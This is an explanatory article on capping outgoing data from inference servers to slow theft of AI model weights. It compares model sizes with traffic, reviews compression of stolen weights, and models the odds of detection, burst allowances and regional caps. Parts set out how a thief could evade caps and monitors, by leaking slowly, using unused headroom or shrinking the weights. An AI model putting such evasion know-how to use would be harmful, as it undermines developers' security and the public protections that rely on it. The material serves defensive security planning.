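# How much of an AI model's weights could be stolen through its outputs before detection

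## Why would limiting outgoing data protect a model's weights?

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, which makes them worth stealing. Their size makes them harder to steal, because they fill a very large file, while the text that a model sends to its users is comparatively small. A developer can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights, so that copying the file out takes days or months instead of minutes. How much this protects the weights depends on how large the file is compared with ordinary traffic, and on how soon somebody would notice the theft.

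### Weights, tokens and file size

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights more than any other part of an AI system. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time. A thief with the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief would also need the architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together, but that is a far smaller secret and may be deducible from the weights. A developer cannot reverse a leak, and by RAND's count at least one of the most capable models of the time, and arguably two, had already leaked.

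Each weight is one number, or parameter, so the file size follows from a multiplication:

file size = number of parameters × bytes stored for each parameter

A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 10¹² bytes, if each parameter is stored in 1 byte. At 2 bytes each, which keeps the numbers more precise, it takes up 2 TB. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) calculates take up 1.342 TB at 2 bytes each.

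A language model's answers are much smaller than its weights. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text somewhat shorter than a word. RAND puts the rate at about four tokens to three English words, so a 750-word answer is about 1,000 tokens. At 2 bytes per token, the figure Sarbakysh and Moskvin use for lightly compressed text, that answer takes up about 2,000 bytes. A 1 TB weight file is as large as about 500 million such answers.

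### Why the machine cannot simply go offline

If nobody needed to use the model, its owner could lock the weights in a room with no network connection. RAND recommends this at its highest security level, except for weights in production use. Those weights are held on inference servers, which use them to answer users' requests and send back each answer token by token. The users are outside the developer's protected network, so there has to be some egress, the security term for data leaving such a network.

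A server that only answers requests has little to send besides the answers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that copies of a model need to exchange huge amounts of data with one another during training, but a copy that only answers requests needs nothing from the others. Its operator can therefore limit outgoing bandwidth, as long as enough remains for the answers.

According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), the defender benefits because the weights are large and a model's work is predictable, consisting of matrix multiplications and text. The attacker benefits because customers expect to call the model an extremely large number of times a day.

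### Bits and entropy

File size measures storage, and storage can overstate how much a message tells its receiver. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, offers a stricter measure. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely; eight bits of storage make a byte. The entropy of a source of messages is the average number of unpredictable bits in a message:

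H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of message x, and the sum runs over all possible messages. One toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. One toss of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, though a plain record of the result takes 1 bit of storage. Shannon proved that no lossless code can average fewer bits than H, and that some code averages within one bit of H.

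Ordinary text is fairly predictable, so its entropy is well below its storage size, and a developer may be able to compress it and send the same answers under a lower limit on outgoing data. Entropy also limits steganography, because someone hiding a message inside ordinary text cannot reliably fit in more bits than the entropy of that text. Weights are much harder to compress. Rinberg and colleagues model them as a random string, which would give a 1 TB file the full 8 trillion bits of entropy. This slightly overstates how much data a thief would have to send, because real weights do compress to some extent.

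### Caps and detectors

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued for limiting outgoing data in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024). Exfiltration means copying data out without permission. Most of what security teams protect is small. Greenblatt gives the examples of dissidents' emails and source code, which a thief can send out in moments. Weights are large, which Greenblatt thought might make them much easier to secure. At the extreme, a developer could set the limit so low that even an attacker in full control of the servers couldn't get the weights out, while paying customers would notice no difference.

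An egress cap is an enforced upper limit on how much data may leave in a given time. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a single wire. If the only wire out of a machine carries at most 100 gigabytes (GB) a day, nobody can take more than 100 GB in a day, whatever they have done to the machine. A 1-terabyte file would take at least ten days, and longer if the wire also carries customer traffic. The limit has to cover the combined output of every server that holds a copy of the weights, because separate allowances add up.

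Unlike a limit on outgoing data, a detector examines what goes out and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. For example, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes having a small language model read the outgoing text and flag any text to which it assigns a low probability. Such a filter limits only how much can leave unnoticed, not how much can leave in total, and even that limit depends on somebody responding to the alarm.

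*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers against the most capable states, calls for hardware that limits the rate of outgoing data and keeps the weights in "even if attempts go undetected". It also calls for monitoring, but as a separate layer, so that the cap still works if the monitoring fails. According to the draft, the cap depends on the model being substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where it isn't, the draft calls for other controls.

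A cap on outgoing data and a system for detecting theft each do little alone. Without a cap, the whole file could be gone before anyone responds to an alarm, and a cap without a detector only delays a patient thief. Together they limit how much a thief can take before being stopped. If the cap is 100 GB a day and the developer needs three days to notice a blatant theft and cut the connection, the thief gets at most 300 GB, less than a third of a 1 TB model. A thief who wants to stay hidden has to copy the weights slowly enough for the detector to miss it, but can continue for as long as they are worth having. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a leak lasting days or weeks gives a response team a chance to act, while one lasting months or years may deliver a model that no longer has much value.

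Karvonen notes that a good filter lets the developer either raise the cap on outgoing data without added risk or leave it unchanged and lose fewer weights per hour.

### What the defender has to be able to trust

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do and what the defender can rely on. Rinberg and colleagues assume that an intruder fully controls the inference server and can alter every message it sends, while an accomplice outside poses as a customer and chooses the requests. RAND gives reasons to assume such a strong attacker. Security researchers reported almost 30,000 critical software vulnerabilities over a decade, and RAND expects capable attackers to hold several unreported ones at any time. A defence that assumes the server is already compromised does not depend on how the intruder got in.

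A limit on outgoing data assumes that the defender can trust the device that counts it. An intruder who could reset the counter, or open a second way out, would face no cap. The simplicity of counting bytes supports this assumption. Greenblatt suggested splitting the signal in the outgoing fibre-optic cable among several independent counters, some of them made by unusual manufacturing processes in case ordinary chips contain backdoors. The counters would have no internet connection, only an on-site display for staff to read. Greenblatt would also use cables that physically cannot carry data fast, so that copying all the weights would take a long time even if every counter failed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further, with data diodes, which let data through in one direction only, and components that engineers formally prove correct.

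A cap on outgoing data is cruder than a detector, but fewer things have to go right for it to hold. In the detection scheme of Rinberg and colleagues, a separate server re-runs a random sample of logged requests and compares the results with the original outputs. The defender has to trust that server, the log, and the secrecy of the sampling. An answer that left without being logged would escape the check.

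Limiting data sent over a network doesn't stop a person from walking out with a disk, and both Rinberg and colleagues and Karvonen leave physical theft aside. Greenblatt pictured a building with one entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and five-person maintenance crews whose members watch one another. Some disks may have to leave legitimately, because under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, any transfer too big for the capped link would go out on encrypted physical media, under guard.

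Rinberg and colleagues also assume that there are no side channels, which leak data through things like the timing of messages instead of their content. A byte counter would miss these leaks. Greenblatt expected that engineers could keep them negligible, though perhaps only if the intruder does not control the computers that operate the cable.

Even if the counter works, a cap leaves two other gaps. It protects only the copies of the weights behind it, and RAND warns that one less secure copy elsewhere can undo an otherwise thorough defence. An intruder might also run the model unmonitored on the hijacked server, without taking the weights. Greenblatt judged this considerably less bad than losing the weights, but still capable of causing huge problems.

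### How much confidence the proposal started with

Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 25% that limiting outgoing data could, relatively cheaply, force attackers to defeat the data centre's physical security to get the weights. Greenblatt also estimated a chance of about 60% that serious work on compressing outputs and restricting uploads would provide a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees.

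These are one person's informed guesses. Greenblatt disclaimed any expertise in security and had spent about four hours on the text and 30 to 50 hours on the topic, and no specialist had reviewed the result. Greenblatt also did not claim that the general proposal was original, and supposed it was already well known. Greenblatt identified the ratio of tokens a model generates to its number of parameters as the quantity that would change the odds most. Greenblatt guessed that a leading model's lifetime output would exceed its size by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and noted that AI companies hold private data that could improve this estimate.

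RAND interviewed 32 experts, including senior security staff at AI companies and government officials, and reported a "heated debate" over limiting the output rate of systems that can access the weights. Some called it an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate use. Others thought it was ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming that use.

Limits on outgoing data have since come into use, at Anthropic among other places, and Thiergart and colleagues included them in their draft requirements. But the sceptics' objections still stand, because the draft describes a network with no outside connections, where the model works for the developer's own researchers and much of the data-heavy work can be moved inside the capped boundary. A company that sells access to the public doesn't have that option, and the lowest cap it can set depends on how much text its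 customers generate.

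## How does a model's size compare with its normal output?

A cap on outgoing data sets a minimum time for copying a model out:

minimum transfer time = file size ÷ permitted egress

A 1 TB file takes ten days to steal at 100 GB a day, or one day at 1 TB a day. These times assume that the thief can use the entire allowance. With only a tenth of it, the theft takes ten times as long.

A developer can't set the cap below what its customers need, so the protection it gives depends on how the model's size compares with its normal output.

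### The published estimates

Greenblatt compared a model's size with the total output it would send in its lifetime. If that total is smaller than the weights, and a cap limits outgoing data to that amount, a thief can never copy all the weights, however long the theft goes unnoticed.

The calculation was for a hypothetical model two generations after GPT-4. Greenblatt took GPT-4 to be about 1 TB and assumed that each generation would have ten times as many parameters, which gives 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 TB. To get a very large amount of output, Greenblatt imagined the model writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth:

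8 × 10⁹ people × 10⁵ tokens = 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens

At 2 bytes per token, that is 1,600 TB, 16 times the size of the weights. Greenblatt got the total below the size of the weights only by assuming, optimistically, that the developer could compress its answers to 0.1 bits per token. The books would then be 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

Greenblatt also had an economic reason to expect the ratio to stay moderate. If a company's best model generated far more tokens than it was trained on, the company would probably have done better to spend more on training. Greenblatt applied this argument only to a company's best model, because companies build weaker models for heavy use.

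In a later note, Greenblatt called the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers had shifted towards smaller models. Greenblatt guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. At 1 byte per parameter, its weights would take up 100 GB, which could be sent out in one day under a cap of 100 GB a day.

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI outputs about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model's weights also take up about 1 TB. Capping output at normal traffic would therefore delay a thief by about a day. The traffic estimate is based on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. The estimate assumes that each token takes 2 bytes and that half the tokens are output, and it relies on a guess that OpenAI produces four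 times as much as OpenRouter.

One trillion tokens at 2 bytes each is 2 TB, not the 500 GB given in the calculation. With this corrected, the same assumptions give 4 TB a day, enough to carry out a 1 TB model in six hours. But half is probably too high a share for output, because models take in much more text than they produce. With an output share of 10%, the corrected total is 0.8 TB a day, close to the original estimate.

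The 10% figure comes from a reader's reply to the post. The reader started from Google's count of about 1 quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens a month in July 2025. A tenth of that, at 2 bytes per token, is about 7 TB a day, or 700 GB for each of ten data centres. Google's count had doubled in two months, and the reader noted that eight more months at that pace would multiply it by 16. The reader settled on 1 to 10 TB for both the weights and each data centre's daily output. Roy Rinberg, who wrote the post, largely agreed. With these ranges, the minimum transfer time is between 2.4 hours and ten days.

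### Newer figures

Google's traffic has grown more slowly than that extrapolation. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's APIs, which let other companies' software use its models, handled 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion a year later. At that rate, traffic doubles every five or six months and grows less than threefold in eight months. OpenAI's APIs handled about 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, by the reader's figures, and more than 15 billion by the end of March 2026, according to the trade publication The Stack.

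The table converts these counts into text sent out per day, at 2 bytes per token, for output shares of 10% and 50%.

| Traffic | Tokens per day | Text sent if 10% is output | Text sent if 50% is output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, November 2025 | 1 trillion | 0.2 TB | 1 TB |
| OpenAI APIs, October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 1.7 TB | 8.6 TB |
| OpenAI APIs, March 2026 | 21.6 trillion | 4.3 TB | 21.6 TB |
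| Google APIs, third quarter of 2026 | 46 trillion | 9.2 TB | 46 TB |

These figures are rough. According to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, such counts mostly reflect computing effort, not practical use. The counts also cover all of a company's models, while a thief may want only one. However, the API counts leave out the companies' own chat apps.

Publicly reported model sizes have also risen, but by less. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, lists DeepSeek V4 at 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-R1. The reader's reply cites Elon Musk as saying that xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4 have 3 trillion parameters and that the planned Grok-5 will have 6 trillion. It also cites a February 2026 report in which Anthropic discussed securing "multi-terabyte" weights. At 1 byte per parameter, the models with known sizes would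 take up between 0.7 and 6 TB.

AI traffic has largely reached the level Greenblatt imagined, but no model whose size is public has reached 100 TB. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2026 that 100,000 tokens a month was "about the per capita average in the world", The American Bazaar reported. Greenblatt assumed that a model would generate that much, about a book, for each person on Earth over its entire lifetime. Altman's figure covers all companies and probably counts input as well as output, so it overstates any one model's output. Even if only a tenth is output, the world's models together would generate Greenblatt's total in ten months.

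At 9.2 TB a day, a 3 TB model could leave in under eight hours.

### What changes the ratio

Many recent models reason at length before they answer. Users don't need to receive this reasoning, so it doesn't have to count toward the cap on outgoing data. Greenblatt thought this partly made up for smaller models weakening the cap, because a company can use much more computation on each answer without sending out more text.

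Agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and writing code, increase traffic. Their output has to reach the machines they work on, and it counts as egress unless those machines are also behind the cap. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that work through its coding agent, Codex, accounts for 99.8% of weekly output tokens across the company.

Rinberg surveyed about 20 colleagues in AI safety on their use of models, including coding agents, and estimated that the models produced about 5 GB of output a week for the whole group, or 36 megabytes (MB) per person per day. The models received about 20 times as much data as they sent, which suggests that output may be less than 10% of traffic when agents do the work.

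Some people use far more than that. According to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), Altman said the heaviest user inside OpenAI used about 100 billion tokens a month, and he knew of someone outside the company who used even more. If a tenth of those tokens are output, one person legitimately receives about 20 GB a month. High volume on a single account is therefore a weaker warning sign than it was when people only chatted with models.

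Images, sound and video change the ratio much more than text does. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimated how much data a typical user might receive each day from increasingly rich services, the last of them hypothetical. They assumed 100 million daily users and a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, or 3.6 TB. The last column shows the minimum transfer times, calculated by dividing the model's size by the total daily output. These times assume that a thief could use all of the traffic, which Brown and colleagues do not assume.

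| Each user's daily output | Data per user | Data for all users | Minimum time to send 3.6 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 KB | 3 TB | 29 hours |
| The same, plus one image | 1.5 MB | 153 TB | 34 minutes |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 3,000 TB | under 2 minutes |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 116,000 TB | 3 seconds |

For a service that sends video, capping output at the level of normal traffic would not usefully delay the theft of a model's weights. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model from the machines that send the finished media to users. A tight cap could then apply to the language model's own output, which is much smaller. This works only if a separate model produces the pictures or sound, because a valuable model that generates them itself has to send out the large files.

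Companies also spread their traffic over several data centres. If each of ten sites has a cap equal to a tenth of the company's traffic, an intruder who controls one site needs ten times as long as one who could use the company's total traffic. At Google's API volume, sending out a 3 TB model would take a little over three days instead of under eight hours. An intruder who controls all ten sites avoids this delay, because each site can send a different part of the file.

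Defenders are worst off when the secret weights are small relative to normal output. Some organisations run a public model with a private add-on, a small set of extra weights that adapts the model to their work. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives the size of such an add-on as 10 to 200 MB. At the rate Rinberg's colleagues receive data, about 0.7 GB a day, an attacker could extract it in 20 minutes to 8 hours.

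### How small could a stolen copy be?

A thief may not need to send the weights at full size. Brown and colleagues claim that a thief willing to do extensive repair afterwards can first shrink the weights by 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", which would shorten a theft from months to days.

They measured this on two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where random guessing would score about 25%. The reductions are relative to weights stored at 2 bytes per parameter.

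| Model | Original score | Scores after reduction and repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.5 | 55.5 (8 times smaller), 54.9 (14 times), 48.4 (28 times) |
| 7 billion parameters | 70.5 | 65.5 (5 times smaller), 61.2 (7 times), 48.5 (11 times) |

The smaller model comes close to supporting the lower claim, since it lost only 1.6 points when made 14 times smaller. The 7-billion-parameter model does not, since it lost 22 points, about half of its advantage over guessing, when made 11 times smaller, and 5 points at even the mildest reduction. (The paper's labels for these results are reversed, with "low compression" on the row for the smallest file, but its text confirms that 48.5 is the score at the smallest size.) The larger model also received much less repair after compression, so a thief who did more might recover more of its ability.

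The claim of 100 times rests on weaker evidence. Brown and colleagues shrank a 70-billion-parameter model by 160 times and reconstructed weights numerically close to the originals, but they did not test whether the reconstructed model could still answer questions. They think the result suggests that larger models may be easier to shrink, which would make the most valuable models harder to defend because they are also the largest. Nobody has shown that a model with 70 billion parameters, let alone trillions, still works after being shrunk by 100 times.

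The saving from compression also depends on how many bytes per parameter the original file uses. Developers often run models at 1 byte per parameter or less, and a file that is 14 times smaller than the 2-byte version is only 7 times smaller than the 1-byte version. Dividing a trillion-parameter model's 1 TB file by 14 would therefore count part of the saving twice. A cautious defender might still plan for a stolen copy five to ten times smaller than the stored file. For a 1 TB model and a cap of 1 TB a day, this cuts the minimum transfer time from one day to between two and five hours.

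Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to shrink, but gained only 3 to 10%. They had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. The mark helps an investigator trace a stolen model, but does not slow the theft. It survived further training, though they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

### The chance of finishing undetected

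To turn transfer time into a chance of success, Brown and colleagues use a simple formula. If p is the probability that the defender detects the theft on any given day, and the theft takes T days, the thief has to escape detection T times in a row:

P(success) = (1 − p)^T

At p = 1%, a one-day theft succeeds 99% of the time, a ten-day theft about 90%, and a 200-day theft about 13%.

The results depend heavily on p, the daily chance of detection. Brown and colleagues assumed it was 0.1% and did not measure it. At that value, a 200-day theft still succeeds 82% of the time, and shrinking the file enough to make a 100-day theft 16 times shorter only raises its chance of success from 90% to 99%. At p = 1%, the same change raises it from 37% to 94%. In this model, smaller files help the thief most against a defender who is fairly good at detecting theft.

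The formula also assumes that p doesn't depend on how fast the data leaves. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the extra risk a more active attacker might run, which makes fast theft look safer than it probably is. A reader of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* asked whether people would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, as would happen if an attacker used all of the traffic. Rinberg agreed, and replied that using a tenth of the traffic would take ten times as long.

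A worked example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose that a leak of 5 GB a day, which would take 200 days to carry out 1 TB, has a 1% chance of detection each day. If p stays at 1% at any speed, a thief who sends everything in one day succeeds 99% of the time. Suppose instead that the risk at each moment grows in proportion to the leak's speed. The one-day theft is then 200 times as risky while it lasts, but lasts a two-hundredth as long, and the thief's chance is about 13% either way. With a file of size M, a leak of r bytes per day and a risk of k per byte sent, the speed cancels out:

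P(success) = e^(−kr × M/r) = e^(−kM)

A slow thief does better if the risk of detection rises more steeply than the speed of theft, as it would with an alarm that stays quiet below some threshold and almost always sounds above it. The formula that Brown and colleagues use is therefore an extreme case, in which the risk of detection does not depend on the volume of outgoing data. It suits a defender who finds intruders through signs such as a stolen password, but not one who monitors outgoing traffic.

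The assumption that p is constant from day to day is also doubtful. A monitor that can't detect a particular method one day probably won't detect it the next. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the defender's monitor catches the theft with a probability of 2% a day, and a 50% chance that it never catches it. The average probability of detection is still 1% a day, but a 200-day theft now succeeds about 51% of the time instead of 13%. However, a defender who keeps logs may find a pattern over several months that no single day would reveal, in which case p rises with time.

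Finally, the formula assumes that detection ends the theft, but someone still has to investigate and cut the connection. If that takes three days, the thief has to stay hidden only for the first T − 3 days. Any theft that takes less than three days succeeds even if someone notices it immediately.

### Three speeds of theft

Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts by speed, according to what a defender could do about them.

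A fast theft ends before anyone can intervene. For example, an intruder who controls 10,000 servers could take a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1 TB model that is 100 MB per server, which an ordinary 1 gigabit-per-second connection carries in under a second. A cap on the servers' combined output prevents a theft this fast.

An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which leaves time to respond, and a slow one takes months or years. In a comment under *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg gave a two-year theft as an example of one too slow to matter, because newer models would have overtaken the stolen one. Rinberg also wrote that caps are meant to turn fast thefts into intermediate ones, and monitoring and response to turn intermediate thefts into slow ones.

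By the traffic figures above, a cap does not always slow a theft enough to leave much time for a response. With a single cap of 9.2 TB a day, an intruder could steal a 3 TB model in under eight hours. If the traffic is divided evenly over ten separately capped sites, an intruder at one of them needs just over three days. If monitoring also limits that intruder to 1% of the site's traffic, the theft takes about 11 months. A copy one-tenth the size would take about a month.

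How much a slow theft matters depends on why the developer wanted to protect the model. A competitor gains little from a model that others have overtaken, but a model that could help someone build a weapon can still do so after it is commercially outdated. Delaying the theft therefore protects the developer's investment better than it protects the public.

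## How much room must a cap leave for busy periods?

The transfer times so far are based on steady traffic, but real traffic rises in the afternoon and falls at night. If a cap is below peak demand, paying customers lose answers at the busiest times. If it equals peak demand, part of the allowance goes unused at all other times, and a thief can use that part without disturbing anyone. This headroom is the gap between the cap and legitimate traffic at a given moment.

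For a flat cap set exactly at the peak, the average headroom depends only on the ratio of peak to average demand:

unused share of the cap = 1 − (average demand ÷ peak demand)

If a cap on outputs is set at peak demand, a service whose peak is twice its average leaves half of the cap unused, and one whose peak is four times its average leaves three quarters unused.

### How uneven is the traffic?

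*DynamoLLM* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers a week of traffic on two services in Microsoft's Azure cloud, counted in tokens per second. The conversation service peaked at 1.7 times its average and 3.3 times its quietest level. The coding service peaked at 2.8 times its average and 34.6 times its quietest level, and had much less traffic at weekends. A cap set at the coding service's peak would have been about 97% unused at the quietest moment.

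Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a similar ratio in *Hierarchical Prediction-based Management for LMaaS Systems* for an Azure coding service, probably the same one. Its input, measured over half-hour periods, peaked at 3.3 times the average. The highest daily peak was 35% above the lowest weekday peak, so a cap that was just high enough on one working day could have been too low on another.

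Coding tools still follow this pattern now that agents do much of the work. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied a week of GitHub Copilot traffic from 3.2 million users in June 2026. Daytime activity reached four to five times its level in the week's first hour. The ratio to average activity would be lower. The sample came only from American regions, where most people work at roughly the same time. A service with customers all over the world has smoother traffic. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no pronounced daily cycle in four months of requests to a global marketplace for AI models.

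Traffic is also uneven within an hour. *JS$^2$* (2026) describes two short records of requests. In 57 minutes on Azure, the busiest minute had 4.16 times the average number of requests. In two hours on a service running Alibaba's Qwen models, the busiest minute had only 1.36 times the average. The page *Qwen Bailian Trace A* counts the same Qwen requests by the second, and the busiest second had 3 times the average. A per-second cap therefore has to leave much more room than a per-minute cap on the same traffic.

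| Traffic | What the ratio compares | Peak ÷ average | Unused share of a cap at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure conversation, one week (Stojkovic and colleagues) | tokens per second | 1.7 | 41% |
| Azure coding, one week (Stojkovic and colleagues) | tokens per second | 2.8 | 64% |
| Azure coding, one week (Jiang and colleagues) | input tokens, half-hour periods | 3.3 | 70% |
| Azure, 57 minutes (*JS$^2$*) | requests per minute | 4.16 | 76% |
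| Qwen, two hours (*JS$^2$*) | requests per minute | 1.36 | 26% |
| Qwen, two hours (*Qwen Bailian Trace A*) | requests per second | 3.0 | 67% |

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* left headroom out of its estimate of 1 TB a day. Rinberg acknowledged this in the comments and guessed that the buffer needed would stay within the same order of magnitude. Ratios between 1.4 and 4.2 fit that guess.

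However, a cap applies to output, while these ratios measure requests, input, or input and output together. At GitHub Copilot, more than 99% of the tokens were input. Jiang and colleagues found that the Azure coding service's peak input was about twice the chat service's, but the chat service's peak output was nearly four times the coding service's. At a company that offers both, chat may therefore produce most of the output, and its peaks are milder than coding's.

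The number of requests is also an imperfect guide, because answers vary in length. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of billions of requests to Alibaba's cloud, found that the average output length on one service varied by a factor of up to 1.46 within a day. For one model, answers were 18% shorter in the afternoon than at midnight, which partly offset the afternoon rise in requests.

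Average traffic also changes over longer periods. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) tracked 6.12 billion requests to one commercial platform from April 2025 to April 2026. Daily and weekly cycles persisted all year, but total volume rose to a peak in late summer and autumn and then declined. A cap set for autumn traffic would have left much more headroom than needed by spring.

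Public data is less useful for planning for product launches. Zhang and colleagues note that a new model's release can quickly redirect traffic and cause a surge. But a developer knows its own launch dates and can check how traffic changed at its last launch.

### A limit that allows short bursts

A flat cap has to permit the peak rate all day, however briefly the peak lasts. Rinberg pointed to an alternative called a token bucket, a standard traffic limit that allows short bursts but restricts the total. The "tokens" here are permits to send data, not units of text.

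The bucket holds at most b permits, each good for one byte. New permits arrive at a steady rate r, and any that don't fit are lost. To send a byte, the device has to take a permit out of the bucket. Once the bucket is empty, data can leave only as fast as new permits arrive. At the start of any period the bucket holds at most b permits, and another rt arrive during a period of length t, so:

data sent in any period of length t ≤ b + rt

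As long as the intruder can't tamper with the device, this holds whatever happens on the servers behind it.

Suppose customers need 1 TB a day, or 7 TB a week. A flat cap of 3 TB a day permits 21 TB a week, leaving 14 TB unused. A bucket with r = 1.2 TB a day and b = 0.5 TB permits 0.5 + 1.2 × 7 = 8.9 TB in a week, leaving 1.9 TB unused. A thief who took only the unused allowance would need 36 hours to copy a 3 TB model under the flat cap and 12.5 days under the bucket.

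Whether customers would notice the tighter limit depends on how sharply demand peaks. If demand follows the conversation service's ratio, it is 1.7 TB a day for eight hours and 0.65 TB a day for the other sixteen. The busy hours then use up 0.17 TB of stored permits, and the bucket refills overnight. If demand follows the coding service's ratio, it is 2.8 TB a day for eight hours every weekday and much less at other times. The busy hours then need 0.53 TB of stored permits, slightly more than the bucket holds, so the bucket would be empty half an hour before the end of the working day.

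Long surges are a bigger problem. If a successful launch doubles demand to 2 TB a day, the bucket is empty after 15 hours. After that, only 60% of the demand gets through until somebody changes the settings or demand falls.

The burst allowance also weakens security, because a thief can use a full bucket immediately. A stolen copy of a 1 TB model might be five to ten times smaller than the stored file, or 0.1 to 0.2 TB. That would fit in the 0.5 TB bucket, and possibly in the 0.17 TB that the conversation pattern needs. A developer can slow the theft by keeping a flat cap of 3 TB a day alongside the bucket, but if customers use 1 TB a day, a copy that small would still get out in one to two and a half hours. The bucket therefore works best for models whose smallest useful copy is much larger than the burst allowance.

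The cap could also leave less headroom if it followed a forecast of demand, falling at night when demand falls. *AI Greenferencing* (2025) reports a correlation above 0.994 between Azure's traffic in one 15-minute period and the next. This makes traffic easy to predict 15 minutes ahead, but is little help in predicting the next day's peak.

A forecast also depends on past traffic, so an intruder who gradually inflated the traffic might raise the cap. Forecasting would make the device more complicated too, and Rinberg argues for caps partly because they are simple. The limit should take fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a narrow wire.

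### Where to count, and over how long

A daily quota seems simpler than a bucket, but if a 1.2 TB quota resets at midnight, a thief with a fast enough connection can send 1.2 TB just before midnight and another 1.2 TB just after. A cap on each second prevents this, but it has to allow for the busiest second and therefore permits far too much over a day. In the *FineServe* data, the busiest 5% of seconds in an hour averaged about 1.9 to 3.6 times as many requests as the hour's average second, depending on the type of model and the hour.

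*DualScale* (2026) finds that Azure's requests come in bursts at every scale from hours to seconds, so no single accounting period suits traffic like this. A developer can combine a loose limit per minute to control speed with a tight limit per day or week to control the total. Delaying some answers by a few seconds would also smooth the shortest bursts.

Location also matters, because busy hours in one part of the world are quiet hours in another. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the traffic of five regions in a public collection of chatbot conversations. Load varied over the day by factors of 2.88 to 32.64 within single regions, but by a factor of only 1.29 when the regions were combined. Buying enough hardware for the combined peak cost 40.5% less than buying enough for each region's own peak.

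If caps scale as hardware costs do, five regional caps would add up to about 1.7 times a single shared cap, but they would slow an intruder who controls only one region. A shared cap avoids that extra room, but all traffic must pass through one counter, or several counters must coordinate, so the defender has to trust more of the system.

A system that Xia and colleagues designed to save hardware may offer a way around this choice. It forwards requests from an overloaded region to one with spare capacity, which adds at most 200 milliseconds to requests that often take seconds. With such forwarding, each region's cap would need to cover only its share of the combined peak. The five caps could then total no more than a single shared cap, without a shared counter.

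Caps on individual servers protect against small break-ins but not large ones. Suppose that 10,000 servers each send 100 MB a day to customers and each have a cap of 300 MB. An intruder on one server could send out 200 MB a day without exceeding the cap, so stealing 1 TB would take almost 14 years. An intruder on all 10,000 would need 12 hours, the same as under a single cap of 3 TB a day for the whole group. Per-server caps also need extra room for uneven workloads, because the software that distributes requests can't predict how long each answer will be.

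A developer could reduce the peaks by limiting its largest customers individually. Xiang and colleagues traced most of the irregular bursts in Alibaba's traffic to a few top clients, while most clients were stable and predictable. If those top clients had their own limits, or agreed to announce large jobs in advance, the overall cap could leave less room for unexpected bursts.

### Slowing traffic or stopping it

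When traffic reaches the cap, the device can delay the excess or discard it. Both methods enforce the same limit of b + rt, but customers experience them very differently.

*Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of demand on Microsoft's cloud. People using a chatbot or a coding tool expect an answer to start within a second to a minute, and their requests follow a daily cycle. Batch jobs, such as summarising a company's documents overnight, may have 24 hours to finish, and arrive at a steady rate all week. If the bucket runs low in the afternoon, the developer can hold the batch jobs until night and leave the permits for people who are waiting. This frees only as much room as the batch jobs would have used, and Microsoft's cloud received fewer batch requests than interactive ones.

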